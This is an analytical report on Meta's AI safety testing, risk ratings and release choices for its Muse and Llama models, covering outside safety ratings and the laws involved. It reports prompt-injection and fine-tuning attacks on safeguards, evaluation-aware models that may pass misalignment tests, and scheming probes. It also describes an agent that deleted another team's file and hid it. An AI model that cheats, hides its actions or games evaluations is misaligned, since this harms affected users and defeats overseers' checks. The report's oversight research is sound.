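| ExploitGym | – | 0.8 | 14.8 | – |

The new model was close to its rivals on puzzles but far behind on the harder tests. Even so, Meta wrote that it could not rule out a high risk level for hacking before safeguards. The framework helps explain this, because it gives a model a provisional high rating if the model solves at least 75% of the simple puzzles in any category within ten tries. If Meta used puzzles like those in Cybench, the new model, which solved 92.9% on its first try, would easily meet that condition. It also scored 0.5% on the attack scenarios, so at least one attempt succeeded, while none of the April model's attempts did.

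Meta took the more cautious reading of its own results on those scenarios, as it had with biology in April, although it could have argued for leniency by pointing out that GPT-5.5 was about 50 times as successful. It also kept the high chemical and biological rating for two of its three weapons outcomes. The model had improved at evading the screening of orders for genetic material, from 54.1 to 63.2, and at using biological design tools, from 39.2 to 55.2.

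Meta extended its safeguards to cover use by developers and trained the model to refuse a wide range of requests for help with hacking. On Meta's private test of cyber misuse, attackers succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% to 42.5% for three rival models. On a separate test of catastrophic misuse, the rate was 3.9%, close to Gemini's 3.1% and well below the rates for the other two. Meta did not describe all its safeguards because the details could help people defeat them. Outsiders can therefore compare refusal rates but have to trust Meta about how well it detects and stops repeated misuse.

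The new model was also much better at resisting manipulation. Hidden instructions in AgentDojo tests succeeded 0.7% of the time, down from 11.9%, and the model complied with 3.4% of AgentHarm's harmful requests. Meta had mostly fixed the weakness it identified in April by the time it offered the model with the tools that made the weakness dangerous. This is how a staged release should work, although the available evidence doesn't show whether Meta would have delayed the launch if the fixes had failed.

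Some of the apparent improvement from Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1 came from changes to the tests. In April, Meta reported that adaptive attackers succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. In July, it reported 25.2% for the same model on a test of the same name, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 81.7% to 51.0%. Muse Spark 1.1's rate of 0.5% should therefore be compared with 25.2%, and the improvement is still large.

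The Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7 to 1.1 with the new model. The score on a test of situational awareness, meaning how well a model understands its own circumstances, rose from 29.3 to 55.1. Better training may explain both changes. But a model that understands its situation better may be better at recognizing a well-known test, so the near-perfect score doesn't prove that Meta removed the tendency it had found in April.

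Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 were more capable in general, so their risk before safeguards was probably at least as high. But results for the Spark models are a poor guide to Muse Wonder, because Meta reported that Muse Wonder is strong on unfamiliar work. A safety test made up of familiar tasks could miss some of what it can do.

### Muse Glimmer: a small model and an explicit comparison

Meta made a different safety argument for the first Muse weights it published. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, says the model did not count as frontier AI under the framework because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's preparedness team assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence".

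Meta tested Glimmer's chemical and biological abilities directly and rated the risk moderate or lower. For hacking and loss of control, it inferred the same rating from the results of the original Muse Spark, which was broadly stronger. Inferring a rating this way saves effort and is probably safe for a much weaker model, but less so when the smaller model has been adapted for a new purpose. Meta built Glimmer specifically to use tools and complete long tasks on its own.

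To support its chemical and biological rating, Meta compared Glimmer with models that people could already download. Glimmer performed about as well as others of its size and worse than larger open-weight models. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. Meta's tests of attackers' bottlenecks gave the same rating.

The card shows how capable the strongest open-weight models had become by August. The table combines the card's scores for Glimmer and Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open-weight model, with Meta's earlier results for its closed models.

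| Test | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| Biological weapons knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| Chemical weapons knowledge (WMDP-Chem) | 75.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

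Kimi K3 beat the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. Anyone could therefore download a model with roughly the same scientific knowledge as the one Meta had rated high risk in April. The scores come from different reports and don't measure every skill an attacker would need. But Meta could plausibly argue from them that publishing a model like Muse Spark had come to matter less, even if the model itself was no safer.

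### Which safeguards survive in Muse Spark Open

Meta published Muse Spark Open's weights two months after Glimmer's. The safety case for the closed Muse models had relied on several layers of protection, some of which depend on whoever runs the model.

| Safeguard | On Meta's servers | After download |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | In the model | Still in place |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | In the model | In place at first, but may not last |
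| Filters on requests and answers | Run by Meta | Only if the user or hosting company adds them |
| Detection of repeated misuse | Run by Meta | Only if a hosting company does it |
| Monitoring of users over time | Run by Meta | Only if a hosting company does it |

Further training can weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, so researchers have proposed filtering dangerous material out of the training data as a more durable protection. Meta filtered the data for the original Muse Spark but still rated the model high risk without its other safeguards. Unless Meta filtered the later model's data much more strictly, filtering alone probably didn't make that model safe to publish.

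Meta's main addition was "additional safety post-training", extra training after the model had learned its general abilities. Meta reported strong safeguards across the risks it had measured, but it didn't say in the announcement which dangers the extra training covered or whether the safeguards held after someone trained the model further.

The extra training should help in ordinary use, even though Meta acknowledged that users can undo it. Many people will run the model as they downloaded it, and they and the public are safer if it refuses dangerous requests without an outside filter. The training does less to stop skilled attackers, who are the greater concern for catastrophic misuse. On the day of the release, PyTorch announced tools for training the model on new examples and for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired results. Legitimate developers need such tools,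 but their release makes it more important to test altered versions of the model.

Meta said that the model met its framework's thresholds, which could mean any of three things. The extra training may have removed enough dangerous knowledge, which a large drop in the biology and hacking scores would support. The refusals may have survived realistic attempts to remove them, which high refusal rates after hostile retraining would support. Or the model may have added little to the risk from Kimi K3 and other open weights. To show that, Meta would need to compare how much the model and its open-weight rivals each help people with dangerous tasks.

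For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta measured some abilities with a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse. Testing a similar version of Muse Spark Open would show roughly what an attacker could get after removing its refusals. If that version were still at moderate risk or lower, it would matter much less how long Muse Spark Open's refusals lasted.

Thinking Machines, another American developer, published a fuller account of this kind of testing in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company gave four outside organizations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. FAR.AI tested for weapons and hacking abilities, Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and evaluation awareness, Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also addressed hostile fine-tuning, because users can customize open weights.

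The outside testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. Like Meta with Glimmer, Thinking Machines relied partly on comparisons with what people could already download. Unlike Meta, it named the organizations that checked this claim and described what each one tested. Meta named no outside testers in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, though Apollo had examined the original closed model.

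Meta promised at launch to publish a full evaluation report, which would be the natural place for this evidence, but it is unclear whether the company had done so by early December. Meta's April framework sets no deadline for such reports, so a delay wouldn't necessarily break its promise to publish them.

Waiting for the report matters more here than it did for Muse Spark in April, because Meta can't withdraw the weights if readers find a flaw in its tests. But outside researchers can retrain the weights and test the safeguards without waiting for Meta, which they couldn't do with the closed Muse Spark.

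## What have outside ratings and leaked documents shown about Meta's caution?

Most of what is known about Meta's testing comes from Meta, but outside organizations have graded the company several times since 2023. Its transparency score fell from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, while its grade for safety practices rose from an F in December 2024 to a D+ in July 2026. These results are largely compatible, because Meta wrote more safety policy in these years but disclosed less about its models. Two leaks from 2025 add some evidence about how Meta reviewed its consumer products.

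### From most transparent to below average

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI developers one point for each item of information they disclose from a list of 100. The items cover what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and how people use it. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company would gain a point for publishing an alarming test result.

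| Edition | Meta's score | Average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 54 | 37 | +17 |
| May 2024 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| December 2025 | 31 | 41 | −10 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) ranked Llama 2 first of ten models. Open models generally scored higher that year because their developers disclosed more about how they had built them. But Meta also disclosed 57% of the items on risks and 60% of those on mitigations, level with OpenAI and more than twice the average. Meta was far behind OpenAI in capability at the time but was still relatively open about safety.

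The average rose sharply in 2024, largely because the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. Meta gained only six points and lost most of its lead over the average.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, rewrote many of the indicators, so some of Meta's 29-point fall may come from the new questions. But most other companies lost much less under the same change. Amazon fell by 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Only Mistral, which lost 37, fell further than Meta. Companies that prepare their own reports also tend to score higher, and Meta prepared one, while the researchers had to collect Anthropic's information themselves. The new questions therefore probably explain only a minor part of Meta's fall.

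Meta came ninth of 13 companies in 2025. Among the six that the researchers had scored in all three editions, it fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. Meta's rank fell before it closed its flagship models. Under the new criteria, publishing weights earned one point out of 100, and a company could do that while revealing little about how it had made the model. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 30 points, while IBM and AI21 Labs, which also develop open models, averaged 81.

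A lower total doesn't necessarily mean that Meta tested its models less, because only ten of the 2025 indicators directly cover a model's risks and their mitigations. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders would have needed that information to check the accusation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions. The 2025 edition came out before any Muse model, so Meta got no credit for its preparedness reports.

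### A rising grade for safety practices

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. Its staff collect evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts grades the company in six areas, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The overall score is the average of these grades. The table shows Meta's results, including its grades in three of the areas. "Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents.

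| Edition | Overall | Place | Leader's score | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.65 (F) | 6th of 6 | 2.13 | F | D+ | D |
| July 2025 | 1.06 (D) | 5th of 7 | 2.64 | D+ | D | D+ |
| December 2025 | 1.10 (D) | 6th of 8 | 2.67 | D+ | D | D+ |
| July 2026 | 1.32 (D+) | 4th of 9 | 2.66 | C− | D+ | D− |

Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reported that Meta came last in the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta's score then rose in every edition, but the rise of about 0.04 between the institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) was too small to mean much. If four experts grade an area, one of them raising Meta's grade by a full letter is enough to produce it. The 0.22 that Meta gained in the next edition would take about five such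 changes, so it is more likely to reflect a real improvement.

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth, which Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted, is less impressive. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI's score had dropped to 0.65 and the Chinese company Z.ai's to 0.88. Meta was still 0.69 points behind Google DeepMind in third place.

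Nearly all of Meta's progress since 2024 has been in its policies, governance and communication. Its grade for risk assessment was the same in July 2026 as in December 2024, and its grade for current harms was slightly lower. In all four editions, it received an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, is the first edition to cover the period after Meta's first preparedness report. The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June, about five weeks after the date on Meta's report. The reviewers credited Meta with more internal and outside testing but faulted it for not testing whether its model could manipulate people. Meta's grade for risk assessment rose only from D to D+, partly because that area also covers independent review,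 in which almost every company did poorly.

Meta's testing seems to have become weaker in one important respect. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship model the institute assessed, which for Meta was presumably Muse Spark. Meta had run two such studies on Llama 3.1 in 2024. They were more necessary for Muse Spark, which Meta rated as likely high risk before safeguards. Meta ran many more automated tests on Muse Spark than on Llama 3.1, but those tests don't directly measure how much a model helps a person.

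The reviewers also found that Meta had weakened its promise to pause development, as had Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those three companies lead the index and were ahead of Meta in capability, so a company doesn't have to be behind to weaken such a promise.

The Future of Life Institute had not listed a newer edition by early December 2026, so its grades don't cover Meta's later preparedness reports or Meta's decision to publish the weights of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open.

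### What raters can learn from published documents

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it scores each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the company doesn't mention a principle to 100% if it has put exemplary measures in place. In July 2025 it gave Meta 22%, behind Anthropic (35%) and OpenAI (33%) but just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%). It rated no company's risk management better than "weak".

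Only Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores had fallen since SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, which came before Meta had a framework. Meta's 22% score applies to version 1.1 of its framework, not the stricter version of April 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but a search did not find Meta's new score.

The Future of Life Institute's grade for Meta's framework isn't independent of SaferAI's rating, because the institute uses SaferAI's criteria and draws on its evidence, though its own reviewers decide the grades. The reviewers gave version 2 of the framework a C−, up from a D+ for version 1.1, and praised how it described threats. One reviewer complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with the numerical examples in version 2.

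A larger drawback of relying on documents is that a company can improve its grade by writing a policy before it changes what it does. Meta's biggest gain in the safety index, 0.41 points, came between December 2024 and July 2025. In those months it published its first framework, and its grade in that area rose from F (0) to D+ (1.3). Because the area is one of six, that rise adds about 0.22 to the overall score, roughly half of the gain. Meta also released Llama 4 in those months, with a launch post that gave no results on weapons or hacking. Its grade for risk assessment fell from D+ to D, but the new framework more than offset this in the overall score.

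A company that tests carefully but publishes little will look worse in outside ratings than it is. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

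The safety index's criteria have also changed. It had 42 indicators in its first edition, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026. The two added in 2026 cover serious incidents and military use. Both fall under current harms, the only area where Meta's grade went down. Meta's record on these subjects may have been just as bad in December 2025, when the index had no separate indicators for them.

### How raters treat open weights

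The two indexes treat open weights differently, and both approaches are defensible. Wan and colleagues give a company a point for publishing them. The Future of Life Institute has no such indicator and instead assesses whether a company prevents people from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning. A company that publishes weights can do little to prevent this, so the same release can raise its score in one index and lower it in the other.

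When Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, it should therefore have lost a point for transparency and done better on fine-tuning. Meta's grade for current harms, which includes the fine-tuning indicator, still fell. The index has no fixed weights within an area, so each reviewer decides how much fine-tuning matters compared with other indicators, such as a company's record on child safety.

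Some indicators also depend on the rater's view of where AI should go. The Future of Life Institute records whether companies have endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Meta was never likely to sign, since it has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. This indicator reflects a disagreement about goals as well as a difference in care, but it is one of ten in its area, so it can't explain much of Meta's low grade.

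Tests that outsiders run on the models themselves avoid some of these problems. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results on 17 benchmarks. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary work. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it.

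Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. The margins of error are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could be from about 1% to 8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

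The results that Gray Swan highlighted at launch include none for a Muse model, so they don't show how Meta compares with other developers. The results for other open-weight models can't substitute for a test of Muse Spark Open either. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models did worst, but the two worst on the cheating test were closed models, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Cheating depends on how a developer trains a model, not on whether it publishes the weights.

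### The plan to automate product reviews

The two leaks from 2025 show how Meta weighed speed and growth against safety in documents it expected no outsider to see. They concern Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's chatbots, and contain no evidence about how Meta tests models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons.

The first leak came in May 2025, less than two months after Meta released Llama 4. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had checked almost every new feature for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content, and had to approve features before they could reach billions of users.

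Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks an AI system has identified and what the team must do before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks. But human review is no longer the default, and product teams decide whether to ask for it, according to a version of the report carried by The Public's Radio.

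Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", according to TipRanks. But the internal documents included AI safety and risks to young people among the areas Meta might automate. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025) reports a former Meta executive's warning that the change meant "creating higher risks". heise online's *Internal documents* adds that Meta exempted the European Union, where the law is stricter. The exemption suggests Meta kept more human review where regulators required it.

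The 90% figure alone doesn't show that Meta became careless, because the outcome depends on how well product teams recognize risky changes. Suppose Meta reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are seriously risky, and people have time to examine 100. If the teams refer all 50, reviewers can give each one far more attention than when they had to check everything. If the teams recognize only 40, ten risky changes launch with no human review. The teams also have a reason not to look too hard, because a referral delays their launch.

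### Chatbot rules that allowed romantic talk with children

The second leak is stronger evidence because it concerned rules Meta had already adopted. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. According to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, the rules made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing sexual actions to a child in role-play. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the rules also let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

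Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling material is different from the platform producing it itself. Meta had long defended itself as a host of other people's words, but with a chatbot it supplies the words and writes the rules for them.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and said they did not fit its broader policies. That explanation is hard to accept because Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Fudzilla's *Meta’s AI rules allowed bots to flirt with kids* (2025).

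Those approvals also complicate the criticism of Meta's plan to automate its reviews. People had read and approved these rules, although critics assumed that human reviewers would catch dangers a machine might miss. Internal review of a chatbot, or of a model's ability to help with weapons, protects the public only if the reviewers apply a sensible standard and can refuse approval.

Later in August, Meta changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder (2025). It could do this quickly because it runs the chatbots itself. But it acted only under outside pressure. In a letter released by his office, Senator Edward Markey complained that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. He had already written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023.

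Incidents like these contributed to the D− that the Future of Life Institute gave Meta for current harms in July 2026. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues", citing a $375 million jury finding, and the institute also mentioned incidents with sexual companion chatbots. The reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. Employees who fear such treatment are less likely to report problems, including problems with the catastrophic-risk tests that outsiders can't check.

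## What besides falling behind could explain the changes?

Besides Meta's distance from the leading models, several things changed between 2023 and 2026. New laws took effect, new people took over Meta's AI work, its models became much more capable, the launch of Llama 4 went badly, and Meta began selling access to its models. Some of these happened too late to explain some of the changes in its release standards.

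### Two opposite claims about falling behind

A company that is behind loses users and staff with every week of delay, so it tests less than its models' dangers call for, publishes less and exaggerates its results. This could be called the corner-cutting claim. The added-risk claim is that the company's standard stays the same. While it is behind, its models add little to the dangers of what others already offer, so it can publish weights after light testing, and it becomes more careful as it approaches the frontier.

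| Year | Meta's position | Prediction if Meta cuts corners when behind | Prediction if Meta responds to added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Far behind | Little testing | Little testing, open weights |
| 2024 | Almost level by July | Thorough testing, accurate claims | Thorough testing, more caution about publishing weights |
| 2025 | Far behind again | Rushed testing, inflated claims | Little testing, open weights, accurate claims |
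| 2026 | Catching up | Rushed testing of Muse Spark, more care later | Thorough testing, closed flagship, open weights only for weaker models |

Both claims predict less testing in 2023 and 2025 than in 2024, so finding that pattern wouldn't show which is right. Pressure to catch up could explain why Meta would advertise a score that belongs to a different model, but low added risk couldn't. The two claims also lead to different predictions for Muse Spark, which cut Meta's lag from almost nineteen months to about four and a half. Meta should have rushed the tests if it cuts corners under pressure, but done them thoroughly if it responds to added risk.

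Only the added-risk claim leads to a firm prediction about access, because a company that cuts corners might publish weights to win users or withhold them to earn money. That prediction depends on which models Meta's are compared with. If the comparison includes only models that people can already download, Meta should have been careful with Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which led the open-weight models, and could have been less careful with Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open, which did not.

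Christopher Manning of Stanford made the added-risk argument about Meta in 2023. He said LLaMA's release had made little difference because groups outside Meta had published similar models. Yann LeCun's account of Llama 4 is closer to the corner-cutting claim. He said the team used different models for different benchmarks, but he was describing performance scores, not safety tests.

California's legislature was more cautious than Manning. In SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, it found that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*). As the frontier advances, a company can be a year behind and still have a model that could help someone build a weapon.

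A third view is that falling behind made Meta less open. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* places his strongest support for open models before Meta began to feel it was falling behind. The article's own chronology weakens this argument. It dates the feeling to the development of Llama 3, when executives became obsessed with beating GPT-4, but Zuckerberg published his strongest case for openness with Llama 3.1, after much of that work.

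### California's disclosure law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law's strictest duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Meta's revenue is well above $500 million.

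Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on its risk assessments by the time it releases each new model above the computing limit. The law lets the company set its own standards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribed none and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

Several parts of the framework that Meta adopted in April 2026 closely follow the law. The table compares version 2 of Meta's framework with the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the law and the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

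| SB 53 | Meta's framework, version 2 |
|---|---|
| Covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as well as others that pass a test of capability |
| Counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk | Adds loss of control as a risk area |
| Requires a public summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Promises preparedness reports |
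| Requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, sent to a state office | Promises summaries of these risks to "relevant authorities", as appropriate |
| Requires companies to explain what they redact | Promises to explain redactions as far as is safe |
| Requires an anonymous channel for employees' reports and bans retaliation | Plans an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation |

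Most of these provisions were new in version 2. Being behind OpenAI would give Meta no particular reason to choose 10²⁶ operations as a limit or to promise the authorities summaries about models it uses internally, and the law explains both much better.

SB 53 may also help explain why Meta removed the words "stop development". In 2025 that was a voluntary promise. Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company's lawyers would have a reason to prefer phrases such as "within acceptable levels" and to call numerical limits illustrative. There is no public evidence that Meta's lawyers argued this. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also weakened their promises to pause. A law that applies to the whole industry could explain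 why all four companies weakened their promises, although competition among them could too.

The timing fits the law only loosely. Meta's change log lists no version between February 2025 and 7 April 2026, so the update came three months after the law took effect and one day before Meta launched Muse Spark. The launch probably determined when Meta published the update, and the law probably shaped much of its content.

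SB 53 may not even have required a report on Muse Spark. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Meta reports that Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about

10²⁶ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴,

or 400 trillion tokens. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. The law also counts later training, such as reinforcement learning, but that would have had to use several times as much computing power as the initial training to make up the difference. If the closed Spark models are of similar size, they were probably below the limit, and Meta's reports on them went beyond what California required. Muse Wonder, which Meta built on a larger base model, is more likely to be above it.

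The penalties are also small for a company of Meta's size. A $1 million fine is 0.001% of a $100 billion investment in data centres, so the law probably influences Meta more through the publicity and legal trouble that a violation would cause.

SB 53 can't explain why Meta closed its flagship models, because it has no rule on whether a company may publish weights. An earlier bill, SB 1047, might have affected that choice, because it would have required developers to be able to shut down the models it covered. Critics considered this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Newsom vetoed the bill, and legislators left the requirement out of SB 53. SB 53 also came too late to explain the uplift studies on Llama 3.1 or Meta's first safety framework. The framework's date fits the deadline companies had accepted in Seoul.

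The law also would not have prevented Meta's misleading use of an LMArena score for Llama 4. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a company follows its framework, but not about a chatbot's popularity with voters.

### European rules and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a small incentive to publish weights. Article 53 exempts free and open models from some of the documentation that developers owe the authorities. Constantin explains that to qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a genuinely open licence. The exemption doesn't apply to models that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk, and she expects a frontier release to be one of them.

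Kitson suggests that Muse Spark Open's release fits this exemption. Muse Glimmer is a better example, because Meta released it under the standard Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open's licence requires many companies to seek Meta's permission, so it may not count as free and open, and the model may also be powerful enough to fall under the systemic-risk rules. The exemption would explain why Meta published a small model and kept its flagship closed, but not why it later withheld Muse Ember, which is also small.

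In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which was meant to help companies comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). OpenAI had said a week earlier that it would sign, and Google and Anthropic had not yet announced a decision, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

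Meta, which was far behind, had rejected extra obligations that a leading company accepted. This fits the corner-cutting claim, but a single comparison is weak evidence, and Kaplan objected to the code's legal effect. Meta also still had to comply with the Act after refusing to sign. Kitson notes that the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover and require assessments before a release.

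Two voluntary measures came too late to explain how Meta tested the first Muse models. According to Patience, Meta announced an independent board structure for governing model releases in August 2026, along with Muse Glimmer. On 29 September it joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Meta and five other companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Meta had published its first preparedness report five months before it signed the accord. But if its testing becomes more independent in 2027, the accord will be a more likely cause than any change in how far Meta is behind, because companies ahead of Meta accepted the same terms.

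### New leaders

Meta replaced much of the leadership of its AI work in the summer of 2025. Alexandr Wang arrived in June, and in October 2026 Meta said its "ground-up overhaul" had begun fourteen months earlier, or about August 2025. In an interview on the day Muse Wonder launched, Zuckerberg and Wang discussed their decision to carry out what the hosts called a "complete talent reboot".

The arrival of new leaders explains the timing of Meta's move to closed models better than how far behind it had fallen. Meta was already seven months behind when it published Llama 4's weights in April 2025. Three months later the gap was similar, but within weeks of arriving, Wang was discussing a closed flagship with a few colleagues. Meta's framework changed along with its leaders. Version 2 makes the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk responsible for decisions that version 1.1 left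 to an unnamed leadership team.

However, Meta probably wouldn't have hired these people if Llama 4 had succeeded. LeCun said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in it. The change of leadership may therefore be one way falling behind affected Meta's standards, rather than a separate cause.

A change in leadership can't explain the growth in testing between LLaMA and Llama 3.1, which happened under the previous leaders. It also doesn't easily explain what happened in 2026, when the same leaders withheld Muse Spark and then published Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg has also run the company throughout.

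Less is known about Meta's safety staff. The clearest change in 2025 was a plan to automate up to 90% of product risk assessments, which NPR reported in May, before Wang joined. The plan reduced the role of human reviewers when Meta was about to expand its testing of models. The two changes affected different parts of the company, so neither is good evidence of what caused the other.

### More capable models

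Meta attributes its stricter testing to improvements in its models. It wrote in April 2026 that it had evaluated Muse Spark both with and without protections because of the model's advanced reasoning. That reason would apply regardless of what rival models could do.

Falling behind and rising capability are easy to separate as explanations, because Meta's gap with its competitors grew and shrank while its models kept getting better. If Meta's care depended on capability alone, it should never have declined.

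That explanation fits the increases in testing between 2023 and 2024 and between 2025 and 2026. It doesn't fit Llama 4, because Meta published much less safety evidence for it than for Llama 3.1, even though Llama 4 was somewhat more capable.

In the months after April 2026, the capability of Meta's models explains the changes better than how far Meta was behind. Between Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, Meta fell further behind the best model, yet it raised its assessment of the hacking risk and extended its safeguards. If Meta cut corners when it fell behind, or relaxed because its rivals were further ahead, it should have become less strict. Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and under Meta's framework that alone can be enough for a stricter rating.

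Zuckerberg also began to warn about publishing powerful models when Meta had none. Fortune (2025) interpreted his July 2025 memo on superintelligence to mean that the technology might soon be too powerful to release openly. If safety was the real reason for his warning, he was thinking about the models he expected to build rather than Meta's position at the time.

But greater capability can't explain why Meta published Muse Spark Open after withholding the original Muse Spark, which was probably less capable. The added-risk claim can explain it, because Kimi K3 had appeared between the two decisions. Meta's framework allows both kinds of reasoning. For each frontier model, Meta identifies a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies' models, and uses it to anticipate risks and decide which assessments are needed.

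### The reaction to Llama 4

The criticism of Llama 4 gave Meta a reason to be more careful about its claims. *Life After Llama*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, describes Muse Spark as Meta's first new model since the company reorganized its labs, which it did after critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta denied training on test questions, but the LMArena score had damaged its credibility.

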